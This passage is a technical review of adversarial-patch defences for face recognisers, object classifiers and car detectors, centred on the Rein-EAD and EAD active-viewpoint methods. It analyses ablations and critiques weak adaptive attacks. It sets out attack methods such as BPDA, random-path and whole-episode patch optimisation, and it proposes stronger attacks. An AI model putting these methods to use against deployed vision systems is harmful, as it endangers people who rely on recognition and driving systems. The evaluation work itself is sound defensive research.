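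These defences need not make a detector much worse in normal use. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the detectors averaged 92.7% on clean images. SAC and NAPGuard left that figure almost unchanged, while NutNet lowered it to 89.4%. In a separate test with one patch per scene and YOLOv3 as the detector, the certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, scored about 69%, and the leading defences, NutNet and NAPGuard, scored 87%.

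The evaluators also found that locating patches more accurately did not always protect the detector better. NAPGuard outlined patches best, but NutNet, whose outlines were only average, allowed the fewest successful attacks. A purifier can apparently stop an attack by removing enough of the patch's pattern, even if it doesn't locate the patch precisely.

One of the benchmark's experiments supports moving. The evaluators printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres and from angles up to 90° on either side. The purifiers did worst when the camera was within 30° of straight on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Moving to the side should therefore help a purifier too. Rein-EAD's face camera could move only about 20° to either side, which kept it inside the difficult range, but its driving camera could move up to 60°.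 A purifier such as NutNet on a camera with the same range of movement would be much harder for Rein-EAD to beat than any defence in the published tables.

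## Does the gain come from choosing views or from having more of them?

Rein-EAD's lead over the purifiers could come from its extra images, the network that combines them or the policy that chooses them. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these three effects in an ablation, an experiment that builds up a system part by part and tests each version. They ran it on the face recogniser, using impersonation attacks.

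### The ablation

All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are attack success rates.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | MIM | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended recogniser | 88.86 | 100.00 | 98.00 |
| Ordinary recogniser, averaged over random views | 90.38 | 4.17 | 76.77 |
| Perception model, random views | 90.22 | 18.13 | 30.77 |
| Perception model, greedy policy | 89.85 | 3.09 | 11.34 |
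| Perception model, multi-step policy | 89.02 | 2.12 | 12.77 |
| Perception model, multi-step policy, PGD patches in training (Rein-EAD) | 89.03 | 2.10 | 7.37 |

The 98% for the undefended recogniser under 3DAdv is probably too high, since the paper's main results give 89%. Wu and colleagues also tested 3DAdv from viewpoints up to 15° off centre in yaw and pitch, where its patches fooled the undefended recogniser 88% of the time. Starting from 89%, having more views lowers the rate by about 12 points, learning to combine them lowers it by another 46, and learning to choose them lowers it by 19 more.

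More than half of the improvement against 3DAdv therefore comes from the trained perception model. The policy's share is smaller but too large to be due to chance. With about 95 usable face pairs, the true size of the 19-point drop could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 31 points.

These shares depend on the order in which the ablation adds the parts. No version averages the views that the policy chose, and if such a version did well, more of the gain would be due to choosing views. If the random-view version skipped the joint phase of training, some of the 19 points came from extra training, and the comparison overstates the policy's benefit.

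### Planning ahead made no difference against 3DAdv

Replacing the greedy policy with a multi-step one raised 3DAdv's success rate from 11.34% to 12.77%, a difference of about one face pair. The multi-step version probably also took up to 16 views instead of four, so neither planning ahead nor taking more views seems to have helped. Multi-step training did help against an adaptive attack, reducing its success rate from 15.63% to 6.38%, but the value of that result depends on how strong the attack was.

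The last part of the improvement came from adding patches to the training data. PGD patches improved the multi-step version from 12.77% to 7.37%, but patches from a cruder, one-step gradient attack did not improve it (13.18%). The gain from PGD patches is larger than the variation between training runs, but it is only about five face pairs, so it might not appear with a different set of faces.

Yang and colleagues' table leaves out a version of EAD that Wu and colleagues reported in 2024. The greedy policy's 11.34% comes from an EAD trained only on unpatched faces. When Wu and colleagues added patches of random noise to its training, the figure fell to 7.21%, level with the complete Rein-EAD.

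Reinforcement learning did not find better views for resisting 3DAdv on these faces, even with larger patches. When the patch covered 12% of the image instead of 8%, 3DAdv's impersonation attempts succeeded 10.4% of the time against EAD and 15.8% against Rein-EAD. Its dodging attempts succeeded at almost equal rates, 34.8% against EAD and 34.0% against Rein-EAD.

### Why random views are enough against weaker attacks

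Averaging random views cut MIM's success rate from 100% to 4.17%, without a trained perception model or a policy. The complete Rein-EAD reached 2.10%, within the run-to-run variation of the random result. Random averaging also limited EoT's success rate to 5.05% and GenAP's to 8.33%. These are three of the four attacks behind the claimed 95% reduction, so moving the camera at random and averaging the views can achieve much of that reduction.

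MIM optimises its patch for one view. Suppose that, with the glasses on, the wearer's similarity to the victim is 0.60 from the front but only 0.05 from each of three other positions. If the merged similarity is roughly the average of the four, it is about 0.19. EAD's threshold for a match is 0.24, so the attack fails even though the first view was badly wrong.

3DAdv optimises its patch for viewpoints up to 15° off centre, which covers most of the camera's permitted range of about 20° in yaw and 14° in pitch. For example, the patch might give similarities of 0.40 from three positions and 0.05 from a fourth, for an average of 0.31, and the recogniser would still accept the wearer as the victim. These patches fail in only about one view in eight, so a random set of four views will usually contain too few failures to lower the average enough for the recogniser to reject the wearer.

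Yang and colleagues conclude from the 76.77% that the patches' sensitivity to viewpoint is not the only reason their defence works. That seems right for 3DAdv, but this sensitivity explains most of the effect for the other three attacks.

With random views, the trained perception model did worse than a plain average against the weaker attacks. MIM succeeded against the trained model 18.13% of the time, EoT 18.62% and GenAP 22.19%. One possible reason is that a plain average of four views limits each view to a quarter of the result, while a trained network may give most of the weight to a convincing but deceptive view. Using the policy to choose views offset this disadvantage, lowering MIM's success rate to 3.09%.

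### What happens as the views accumulate

Both Tsinghua papers also plot, after each camera movement, how far the patch shifts the similarity between two faces. The shift shrinks as views accumulate under EAD's learned policy, but not when the same trained network is given random movements, even with more movements. This is the most direct evidence that choosing views matters, but it may exaggerate the difference because the network had most recently trained on the kind of views its own policy selects.

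The curves are hard to reconcile with the ablation. If extra random views don't reduce the effect of the patch, it is unclear how the perception model cut 3DAdv's success rate to 31% with random views. Much of the benefit may already be present at the first view. The attacker computed the patch against the backbone, but the transformer behind it produces a different embedding, so the patch may not work on the full model. However, an attack that took the transformer into account did no better, at 31.13%, which counts against this explanation. Testing the perception model on four copies of the same image would show how much of its robustness depends on having different views.

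Yang and colleagues report that Rein-EAD reduces the shift more steadily than EAD, whose curve oscillates. They attribute the oscillation to EAD's greedy choices, but Wu and colleagues had described EAD's curve as declining consistently. EAD trained on episodes of only four views, so it could look unstable in longer episodes for reasons unrelated to its greedy choices.

EAD gets worse when it runs past its training horizon. On unpatched faces, its accuracy rises over the first few views, then falls after the fourth, probably because its transformer wasn't trained on longer sequences. An operator therefore can't improve EAD just by letting the camera run for longer.

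Rein-EAD can take 16 views, but its accuracy on unpatched faces is 89.03%, lower than the 90.38% from simply averaging random views. Evidently, a learned policy was not needed for good accuracy without an attack.

Some errors also persist no matter how many views the camera takes. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on scanned objects, a patch covered the face of a green doll, and Rein-EAD kept classifying the doll as broccoli because other angles didn't make up for the features hidden by the patch.

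### Choosing where to look within one image

Some systems choose where to look without moving a camera. They examine parts of a single image in turn, often imitating the eye, which sees sharply at the centre of its gaze and coarsely around it (foveation). They provide a partial test of whether choosing helps, because they select among pixels they already have and receive no new views.

The early results conflict. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, found that foveation weakened adversarial noise and suggested that combining several fixations might make a network more robust. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, built a classifier that bases its answer on a few small patches it selects from the image, but reported that the models they explored were "not substantially more robust than traditional CNNs", the standard type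 of vision network.

Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) were more positive in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*. One of the two systems they tested, GFNet, glances at a shrunken copy of the whole picture and then examines up to three crops, whose positions a network chooses. The attacker computed faint noise on an ordinary network, either ResNet34 or ResNet50, and added it to ImageNet pictures. None of these attacks was adaptive, because the attacker knew nothing about the glimpses.

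Mukherjee and colleagues report two to three times the accuracy of an ordinary network under attack. But GFNet also works at low resolution, and shrinking a picture blurs faint noise. To measure this effect, they shrank the attacked pictures and gave them to a plain ResNet50. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each system classified correctly when the noise came from PGD.

| Image width | Noise computed on | Plain network, no attack | Plain network, attacked | GFNet, no attack | GFNet, attacked |
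|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 pixels | ResNet34 | 52.42 | 46.03 | 75.88 | 57.82 |
| 96 pixels | ResNet50 | 52.42 | 46.00 | 75.88 | 51.85 |
| 128 pixels | ResNet34 | 64.42 | 54.10 | 76.70 | 55.46 |
| 128 pixels | ResNet50 | 64.42 | 51.41 | 76.70 | 45.98 |

At full size, noise computed on ResNet50 reduced that network's accuracy to zero. Shrinking the pictures to 96 pixels brought it back to 46%, and GFNet's glimpses added only six points. At 128 pixels, the plain network did better than GFNet against the same noise. The plain network also lost less accuracy to the attack in every row, even though it was trained on full-size pictures and classified small ones poorly.

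GFNet clearly outperformed the plain network when the attacker shrank the picture before computing the noise, so that resizing could not blur the noise. At 96 pixels, with noise from ResNet34, GFNet classified 34.40% of pictures correctly, compared with 13.24% for the plain network. The glimpses may explain this, but GFNet had also trained on small pictures. Testing a plain network with the same training would have separated the two explanations.

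The other system, FALcon, starts from a grid of fixed points, expands a box around anything that looks like an object, and passes the most confident crop to an ordinary classifier. Mukherjee and colleagues found that noise spoiled some starting points, but others still led to the right label. On 1,000 pictures under a stronger transfer attack, FALcon scored 34.7%, GFNet 49.0% and the ordinary network 3.5%. An adversarially trained network, which looks at each picture once, scored 50.2%, but it was much less accurate than the others on clean pictures.

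This work only weakly supports the idea that choosing where to look makes a system robust. It also concerns faint noise, which is easier to blur away than a patch with bold colours.

### Fixed, well-spread views

The Tsinghua ablation does not include a passive system that receives the same number of views from fixed positions, spread as widely as the camera's limits allow. Such a system would need to have no policy and use the same perception model, trained on those views and with the same patches.

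Random movement is a poor substitute because random views can nearly coincide. If the yaw of each view is uniformly random over the 40° range, two views will be within 4° of each other about 19% of the time and only about 13° apart on average. Two fixed cameras at the edges of the range would always be 40° apart. EAD's policy may therefore beat random movement just because it has learned to spread its views out, without adapting them to the particular face or patch.

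If the fixed system let through about 11% of 3DAdv's attempts, as EAD did when trained without patches, the policy would add little beyond good spacing between views. A few stationary cameras could then work as well, and they could take all their pictures at once. If the fixed system let through closer to 31%, the policy would have to be adapting its movements to the images it receives.

Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much a system could gain from choosing where to look. Their network blurs each picture away from a fixation point. They checked whether at least one of 49 fixation points in a grid gave the correct label, and compared this with using five points predicted by a model of human gaze. Finding the best of the 49 requires knowing the correct label, so the result is an upper limit that a real policy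 might not reach.

For the face camera, the equivalent would be to count the faces for which at least one permitted view defeats the patch. If there were few such faces, even a perfect choice of a single view would rarely help, and the defence would have to combine views that are all partly misleading.

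## Does the defence hold against an attacker who knows how it works?

Most of the attacks described so far make no use of Rein-EAD's transformer or its policy. A determined attacker would study both, which anyone can do because Yang and colleagues have put their code online.

Both Tsinghua papers include tests against informed attackers. On faces, the main informed attack fooled Rein-EAD in 4.21% of impersonation attempts, while 3DAdv, which ignores the defence, succeeded in 7.37%. This suggests that the informed attack was weak. On scanned objects, an informed attacker succeeded 28.96% of the time, nearly seven times as often as MeshAdv, the strongest attack that ignored the defence.

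### Obfuscated gradients

PGD and similar attacks need a gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. A defence can stop them by leaving few adversarial examples to find, or merely by making the gradient useless. In the second case, the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can look for them another way.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

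They traced the problem to several causes. A step function, such as PatchZero's threshold, has no useful gradient. Randomness inside a defence changes the gradient from one run to the next. A long chain of computation, in which each result feeds the next, can shrink the gradient towards zero or make it explode. EAD and Rein-EAD contain such a chain, because each image affects the next camera movement, which determines the next image.

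An attacker can work around each of these causes. For components without a useful gradient, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation. BPDA generalises the trick used against PatchZero's threshold. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as EoT does over camera views.

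They also described warning signs, such as an attacker with full access to a defence succeeding less often than one with less access. The attacker with full access can always use the other's patch, so it should do at least as well. If it doesn't, the search for a patch has probably failed, and the low success rate is poor evidence of robustness.

Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests could miss attacks that worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' creators had tried to evaluate them adaptively. A defence may therefore still be breakable when its designers' own adaptive attack rarely succeeds. The result doesn't mean that every published defence fails, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate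 common mistakes.

### Other defences that work at test time

EAD and Rein-EAD do extra work on each case after training. Other defences do this without a camera, for instance by adjusting the image or the network's parameters before answering. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a range of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None significantly improved on defences that stay fixed after training, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect.

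Diffusion purifiers are a close technical parallel. They add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps, which is meant to erase the adversarial pattern as well. Computing an exact gradient through all those steps can take a great deal of memory, so evaluators have often approximated it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, designed attacks better suited to these defences and measured much lower robustness than earlier tests had. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) attributed part of the remaining apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and to the practice of judging each image by a single random purification.

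These precedents show how easily a long computation can make a defence look stronger than it is. They don't show that moving a camera is futile, because the earlier defences reprocessed an image they already had, while a moving camera can collect evidence that the first image lacked.

### Four ways to attack a moving defender

Wu and colleagues designed four adaptive attacks for EAD, and Yang and colleagues reused them for Rein-EAD. All four build on 3DAdv and keep its settings.

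The main one optimises the patch over random camera paths. The attacker replaces the policy with one that picks every movement at random from the permitted range, and then solves

maximise over p: E [ L( ŷ_H, y ) ]

Here ŷ_H is the prediction after the last view, and E averages over starting positions and random paths. This formula is for dodging; to impersonate someone, the attacker instead pushes the merged embedding towards the victim's. The attack uses the real transformer, so, unlike 3DAdv, it accounts for how the defence combines its views.

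Another attack corrupts the belief. The attacker runs the defence on the same views with and without the patch, and makes the two beliefs as different as possible:

maximise over p: E ‖ b_H − b⁺_H ‖²

where b⁺_H is the belief without the patch.

An attacker targets the policy to make the camera stand still. If the wearer's glasses fool the system from the front and the camera never leaves the front, the defender loses its main advantage. The attacker's objective therefore rewards a wrong answer and penalises movement, with a constant c, set to 100, balancing the two.

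The last attack computes gradients through the whole episode. It tracks how changing a pixel in the patch affects the first image, then the first movement, the second image, and so on to the final answer. In principle, this is the most powerful of the four attacks, because it can find a patch that steers the camera towards views where the patch works.

It also needs the most graphics memory. Wu and colleagues fitted a four-view episode of EAD onto one consumer graphics card with gradient checkpointing, which recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them all. Yang and colleagues could not extend this to Rein-EAD's 16 views.

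### The results on faces

The table gives attack success rates as percentages, with 3DAdv for comparison.

| Attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | Rein-EAD, impersonation | Rein-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DAdv (ignores the defence) | 7.21 | 13.68 | 7.37 | 13.54 |
| Random paths | 8.33 | 22.11 | 4.21 | 8.16 |
| Corrupt the belief | 1.04 | 10.11 | 2.11 | 3.06 |
| Make the camera stand still | 9.38 | 16.84 | 2.17 | 2.06 |
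| Whole episode | 7.29 | 15.79 | – | – |

Passive defences did far worse against adaptive attacks. Yang and colleagues attacked JPEG and LGS with BPDA, which treats the cleaned image as if it were the original when computing gradients. They used a similar method to get past the thresholds in SAC and PatchZero. EoT impersonation attacks had succeeded against the EoT-trained PatchZero only about 3% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time. Against LGS, the adaptive attack's success rate was 38% for impersonation and 79% for dodging.

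Yang and colleagues also report a "worst-case" rate for each defence. Rein-EAD's rate is 7.37% for impersonation and 14.43% for dodging, compared with 48.83% and 78.92% for LGS, the best passive defence by this measure. They describe Rein-EAD's figures as the worst over two adaptive attacks, but 7.37% is higher than any adaptive impersonation result in the table and the same as the 3DAdv result. The worst case therefore seems to include attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. The 14.43% matches none of the individual results.

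Rein-EAD still has a large lead by this stricter measure. However, the attacks on the purifiers ran the full defence, while the random-path attack on Rein-EAD left out its real policy. A fair comparison needs attacks of similar quality on both kinds of defence.

### A better-informed attacker who does worse

All the adaptive attacks on Rein-EAD did worse than 3DAdv. An informed attacker could have used the 3DAdv patches and succeeded 7.37% of the time instead of 4.21%, or 13.54% instead of 8.16% for dodging. The adaptive figures therefore understate the best an informed attacker can do.

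The gaps amount to about three face pairs for impersonation and five for dodging, so either one could be luck. But the ablation from the previous section shows the same reversal for every version with multi-step training. These figures are for impersonation:

| Version | 3DAdv | Random paths |
|---|---|---|
| EAD, no patches in training | 11.34 | 15.63 |
| EAD, random-noise patches in training | 7.21 | 8.33 |
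| Multi-step policy, no patches in training | 12.77 | 6.38 |
| Multi-step policy, one-step gradient patches | 13.18 | 5.14 |
| Multi-step policy, PGD patches (Rein-EAD) | 7.37 | 4.21 |

With EAD, the informed attacker did slightly better than the uninformed one, as expected. With the multi-step versions, it succeeded only about 40% to 60% as often. This pattern looks systematic, even though the results are not independent because all the versions probably faced the same 100 face pairs.

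It also casts doubt on one of Rein-EAD's main claimed advantages over EAD. Multi-step training appeared to help against informed attackers, but 3DAdv's success rate did not fall. Reinforcement learning may have made the defence more robust specifically to informed attackers, but a simpler explanation is that the random-path attack works less well on longer episodes.

The results for noise-trained SAC have the same fault. The adaptive impersonation attack succeeded 48% of the time, while GenAP, which ignores the defence, succeeded 68% of the time. Weak adaptive attacks are therefore a problem throughout the evaluation, and they don't always favour Rein-EAD.

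### Why random paths may make a weak attack

Wu and colleagues chose random paths because they cover every route the real policy could take. A patch that worked on all of them would beat EAD. But the attacker only needs a patch that works on the path the camera actually follows, and one may exist even if the search for a patch that works on every path fails.

Suppose the policy usually ends up looking at the wearer of the glasses from the upper left, in a region that makes up a tenth of the permitted range. If random views are spread evenly, only about one in ten falls there, so the attacker devotes little effort to the views that decide the outcome. Wu and colleagues give some reason to think the policy has such preferences. They write that EAD, in example episodes, favours a distinct viewpoint and keeps to positions where the patch has little effect.

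This undermines the conclusion in both papers that surviving the adaptive attacks shows the defence has not learned a shortcut, such as moving to particular viewpoints where patches fail. A defence that relied on a few such viewpoints could survive the random-path attack because that attack rarely samples them.

Yang and colleagues label the random-path attack BPDA, but the original BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass and approximates only the gradient. The random-path attack replaces the policy on both the forward and backward passes, so during optimisation the attacker never sees where the real camera would go.

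The formula for the random paths may cause a further problem. It draws each movement from the full permitted range and adds the movements up without limiting the total. One random change of yaw has a standard deviation of about 12°. The standard deviation of the camera's position is about 20° after three changes, which is already the edge of the permitted range, and about 45° after 15. If the program follows the formula as printed, an attack on a 16-view episode uses many views that Rein-EAD can never reach. If the program instead stops the camera at the limits, too many views come from the edges. Either fault would matter less for EAD, which makes only three movements, so this could help explain why the attack suits EAD better.

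The attack probably also inherits a restriction from 3DAdv, which relies on an image generator and so can't set each pixel freely. MIM and EoT, which can, did better than 3DAdv against the undefended recogniser. An adaptive attack without this restriction might find patches that the generator can't produce.

### Problems with the other attacks

The attack on the belief is badly suited to impersonation. It pushes the belief away from its normal value in any direction, but the attacker needs the recogniser to identify them as one particular victim. A heavily corrupted belief may still not resemble anyone on file, so success rates of 1% to 2% are unsurprising. An impersonation attack should instead push the belief towards the one the victim's face would produce. The original attack makes more sense for dodging, where it succeeded more often against EAD, at 10.11%.

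The formula for the stand-still attack contains what looks like a sign error. Both papers print the attacker's goal as

maximise over p: E [ L( ŷ_H, y ) ] + c · ‖π‖²

where ‖π‖² measures the size of the camera's movements. A plus sign rewards large movements, so this attacker would try to make the camera move as much as possible. A minus sign would penalise movement, as the surrounding text intends. The mistake may exist only in print, since the attack was the most successful of the four against EAD impersonation. But if the program contains it as well, neither paper has tested an attack that makes the camera stand still.

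The whole-episode attack used more information than any other attack against EAD, but its impersonation rate was almost the same as 3DAdv's and its dodging rate was only two points higher. It also did worse than the random-path attack. Wu and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, suggest that vanishing or exploding gradients hindered the optimisation, and that averaging over random paths may avoid this.

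That reply is plausible. The transformer takes the stored features from every view as direct input, so the gradient from the final answer to the patch in any one image follows a fairly short route. The long chain runs through the camera movements, and random paths break it. The gradient can also shrink quickly along such a chain. If each movement passed on half of it, for example, an eighth would remain after three movements and about one part in 33,000 after 15.

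But if vanishing gradients stopped the whole-episode attack, its failure is weak evidence that EAD is robust, because a better optimiser might succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described vanishing gradients as one cause of false security. The random-path attack avoids the long chain, but the attacker can no longer steer the camera.

Yang and colleagues also point to the failure of the attacks on single modules. These attacks were sensible to try, because Tramèr and colleagues had found that attacking one weak component can be enough to break a defence. The failure would be stronger evidence if the belief attack had aimed at the victim and the sign in the stand-still attack were certain.

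### Attacks that need no gradients

Yang and colleagues tested two query-based attacks, NAttack and RGF, which avoid gradient problems. Against Rein-EAD, the attacks succeeded in at most 2.12% of impersonation attempts and 1.03% of dodging attempts.

These results would be strong evidence if the attacker had queried the complete system, with its camera moving in response to each trial patch, but the results for other defences suggest that it did not. RGF always succeeded in impersonation against the undefended recogniser but only 4.65% of the time against the LGS defence, which the BPDA attack beat 38% of the time. An attacker who could query LGS itself should probably have done better than 4.65%. Most likely, the attacker optimised the patches by querying the undefended recogniser, then tried the finished patches on each defence. If so, the results show whether those patches transfer to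 Rein-EAD, but are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can experiment with it.

### Scanned objects

On the scanned objects, the adaptive attack succeeded much more often than the attacks that did not account for the defence, as an adaptive attack should. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | MeshAdv (ignores the defence) | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
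| Rein-EAD | 4.34 | 28.96 |
| DIFFender | 61.40 | 45.08 |
| SAC | 10.49 | 57.01 |
| DOA | 7.30 | 59.75 |
| PatchZero | 7.53 | 80.65 |
| PAD | 29.45 | 90.47 |
| LGS | 64.55 | 93.46 |

Under the adaptive attack, Rein-EAD's failures rose from about 46 objects to about 307. The attack succeeded every time against the undefended classifier, so Rein-EAD reduced the attack's success rate by 71%. The advertised 95% reduction therefore doesn't hold on this task against attackers who know how the defence works.

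Rein-EAD still did better than every alternative, and its lead is far too large to be due to chance. Counting each defence's worse result in the table, SAC comes second, with attacks succeeding 57.01% of the time, about twice the rate against Rein-EAD. DIFFender ranks second if only the informed attacker is counted, but that attacker succeeded 45.08% of the time, while MeshAdv, which is uninformed, succeeded 61.40% of the time. This is another case of an informed attacker doing worse than an uninformed one. DIFFender is also a diffusion-based purifier, and it is easy to test such purifiers with attacks that are too weak.

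The contrast with faces has several possible causes. An attacker can fool the object classifier by producing any wrong label, while impersonation requires a match to a specific person. The attacker can also change the object's texture directly, without using an image generator. For objects, the policy outputs a viewing angle, so if the attacker samples these angles directly, random movements don't accumulate and carry the camera out of range.

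The driving results are less conclusive. In the main comparisons for cars, EoT and three other attacks all target the YOLO detector. One of them, SIB, also disturbs the detector's internal features before they reach the transformer, but none targets Rein-EAD's transformer or policy. In CARLA, Rein-EAD's average precision stayed between 82% and 83% under all four attacks, but this is little evidence that it would hold up against an attacker who knows how its camera moves.

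### What the weak attacks leave open

A weak attack gives only a lower bound on how often an attacker can succeed. A better attack might beat Rein-EAD most of the time, or the defence might be as robust as the published figures suggest. To show that it is broken, someone would have to find face patches that beat it often, and none of the published attacks did.

There are also reasons to expect some real robustness. A camera that sees the wearer's face from several sides collects information that no patch on the glasses can remove, because the patch leaves most of the face visible. 3DAdv also succeeds more often as the patch grows, as one would expect if the defence weakened gradually under a stronger threat, whereas a flat success rate would be more suspicious.

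EAD has been tested more thoroughly than Rein-EAD. Wu and colleagues, who published EAD at ICLR in 2024, ran all four attacks on it, including the whole-episode attack, and none succeeded more than 22.11% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against Rein-EAD, but its episodes were too long for the whole-episode attack to be run.

### What a convincing evaluation would contain

The simplest improvement is to start the adaptive search from the 3DAdv patch and keep whichever patch works better, so that the informed attacker never does worse than the uninformed one. Evaluators should also combine the attacks face by face, counting the defence as beaten if any of the patches succeeds. Taking the highest average, as the worst-case figures appear to do, misses faces where the attack with that average fails but another succeeds. If no two attacks on Rein-EAD had succeeded on the same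 face, the three adaptive attacks and 3DAdv would together have beaten it in about 16% of impersonation attempts and 27% of dodging attempts.

A stronger attack on the camera's path would follow the real policy:

1. Run Rein-EAD on the current patch and record where the camera goes.
2. Hold those positions fixed, and compute how each pixel in the patch affects the final answer through the backbone and the transformer.
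3. Adjust the patch and run the defence again, because the new patch may send the camera somewhere else.

This applies BPDA in its original sense, running the real defence forwards and approximating only the gradient. It avoids computing gradients through the long chain of camera movements, and it should need about as much memory as a random-path attack of the same length. It would also work on the scanned objects, because it needs no gradients for the camera's movement. It cannot steer the camera, so the evaluators should add a query-based attack on the complete system, because that attack can find helpful movements by trial and error.

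Limited graphics-card memory need not rule out the whole-episode attack either. Evaluators could limit Rein-EAD to four views and attack it as Wu and colleagues attacked EAD, to compare the two policies under the same attack. For the full 16 views, they could use a card with more memory or compute gradients over a few views at a time. Wu and colleagues trained EAD on eight data-centre cards, each with more memory than the consumer card used for the attack.

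Each attack also needs to run long enough to show that it has stopped improving. The face attacks ran for 150 rounds, a setting carried over from 3DAdv, but a patch that must fool 16 views and a transformer may take longer to optimise. Evaluators could increase the number of rounds and random restarts until the success rate levels off. They could also enlarge the patch until it covers the whole face. The attack should then nearly always succeed, and if it didn't, the attack itself would have to be at fault.

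Finally, 100 face pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Even if 3DAdv were the best possible attack, seven successes in 95 attempts would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 14%.

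## Where can a defender act outside these simulations?

Yang and colleagues tested Rein-EAD only in simulation, although they describe it as suited to real-world tasks. A stronger adaptive attack would show how well the defence holds up in the simulator, but a real camera would face other difficulties, and an attacker might move or change the patch while the camera moves.

### What the simulators assume

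For scanned objects and cars, as for faces, the camera circles one object at a fixed distance, and every movement is exact. The camera always points at the object, so the system never has to search for it. The scene and the patch stay still throughout the episode.

Exact movement is probably the least important of these assumptions. In the face experiments, the transformer receives only image features, not the camera's position, so an error of a degree or two just produces a slightly different view. The assumption that the scene is still may matter more, because the system learned to merge views of a frozen head, while two photographs of a real person taken a second apart can differ in expression and lighting as well as angle.

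Other simplifications help the attacker. The program draws the adversarial glasses from the known positions of their corners, which gets the perspective right but leaves out printing errors and glare. Real glasses would often work less well, as most of the Illinois group's stop-sign patterns did once printed. The simulated results could therefore overstate or understate how well a real defender would perform.

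Real objects may also be in conditions that are missing from the training data. In one of Yang and colleagues' failure cases, a patch on a partly eaten apple left Rein-EAD uncertain no matter how many views it took. They blame the patch combined with the apple's unusual bitten shape, and suggest training on more varied objects.

### Is walking round the patch cheating?

The permitted viewing angles differ greatly between tests. The last column below shows how much of a flat, upright patch remains visible from the most extreme position, compared with a head-on view. It assumes the patch faces the middle of the left–right range.

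| Test | Left–right range | Up–down range | Smallest visible share of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ±20° | ±14° | 91% |
| Scanned objects | ±90° | 0° to 90° | 0% |
| EG3D cars | ±60° | 0° to 30° | 43% |
| CARLA cars | ±60° | 5° to 35° | 41% |

On faces, the camera can barely reduce the patch. 3DAdv covers angles up to 15°, so the camera can leave that range only by moving into the outermost 5° on either side. An attacker could remove even that advantage by optimising the patch over the full 20°.

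On scanned objects, MeshAdv already optimises over every permitted view, but it cannot make a hidden patch visible. If the camera positions were spread evenly over the permitted angles, more than a third of them would show less than a quarter of a flat patch's area.

Yang and colleagues ruled out views of faces that hide the patch. This makes sense for an experiment about combining misleading views, because otherwise a policy could score well by always moving to the side, without learning which views to trust. A robot has no reason to limit itself this way. If it can recognise a mug from behind, it can move there to avoid a patch on the front.

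Moving to where the patch is hidden is a legitimate defence, but it works only if the object is still recognisable from there. A stop sign does not meet this condition, because an edge-on view hides the word along with the sticker. An attacker can also cover the most informative part of an object, as with the doll that Rein-EAD mistook for broccoli, or put patterns on several sides. Repeating the object test with the face camera's narrow limits would show how much of Rein-EAD's result depends on hiding the patch.

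### Robots, cars and fixed cameras

A robot with a camera on its arm comes closest to the simulated defender. It can circle an object on a table, and the object will usually stay still. A drone can also change its distance from the object, and changes in distance weakened the early printed patterns, but wind makes the drone's movements less exact. Extra views take time for both. At two seconds per movement, the 15 movements of a full Rein-EAD episode on a face would take half a minute.

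Movement also gives an attacker a new target. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of agents that find their way through an environment, describes research on designing 3D objects whose appearance makes a navigation agent behave as the attacker wants. The agent follows directions given in language. Making it move the wrong way may be the attacker's whole aim, and moving to look again could take it further off course. The survey calls research on the vulnerabilities of embodied systems limited.

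A car moves constantly but has little choice of view. Suppose a stop sign stands 3 metres to the side of the car's path. The car sees it at an angle of about 3° from 50 metres away and about 17° from 10 metres away. At 50 km/h, it travels between those points in under three seconds. Its distance from the sign changes a lot, but its viewing angle changes little. The CARLA simulator offers the reverse, letting Rein-EAD's camera swing through 120° around another vehicle. At a distance of 10 metres, that is a 21-metre arc, which no driver could follow in traffic.

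Extra views would still be valuable on the road, especially against patterns that don't look like patches. AdvCaT, one of the attacks in CARLA, builds a camouflage pattern from the colours of the surroundings. The EoT-trained PatchZero scored an average precision of 40.5% against it, barely above the undefended detector's 38.9%, because its outlining network failed to find the camouflage. Rein-EAD, which doesn't need to find the patch, scored 82.9%. A test along realistic driving paths could show whether the views available to a moving car would be enough.

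If the camera is fixed, the system can ask the subject to move instead. At a passport gate, the policy's output could become an instruction to turn the head to the left. People can't turn by exactly 12°, but the system could use whatever view it got. However, the subject may be the attacker, who can turn too little or stop at an angle where the glasses fool the system. The gate can then refuse entry. Its operator can also ask the wearer to take the glasses off, which no policy in the simulator can do.

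### Threats that movement cannot remove

Active defence depends on each new view showing the scene accurately. An attacker who breaks into the connection between the camera and the recogniser can alter every frame after capture. They don't need one pattern that works from many angles, because they can add a different perturbation to each view. They could also replace the images altogether, using a program like EG3D, which supplied the simulated faces and can draw a head from any requested angle within its range. Such a program could show the victim's face from wherever the policy sends the camera. Protecting against this requires securing the camera and its connection.

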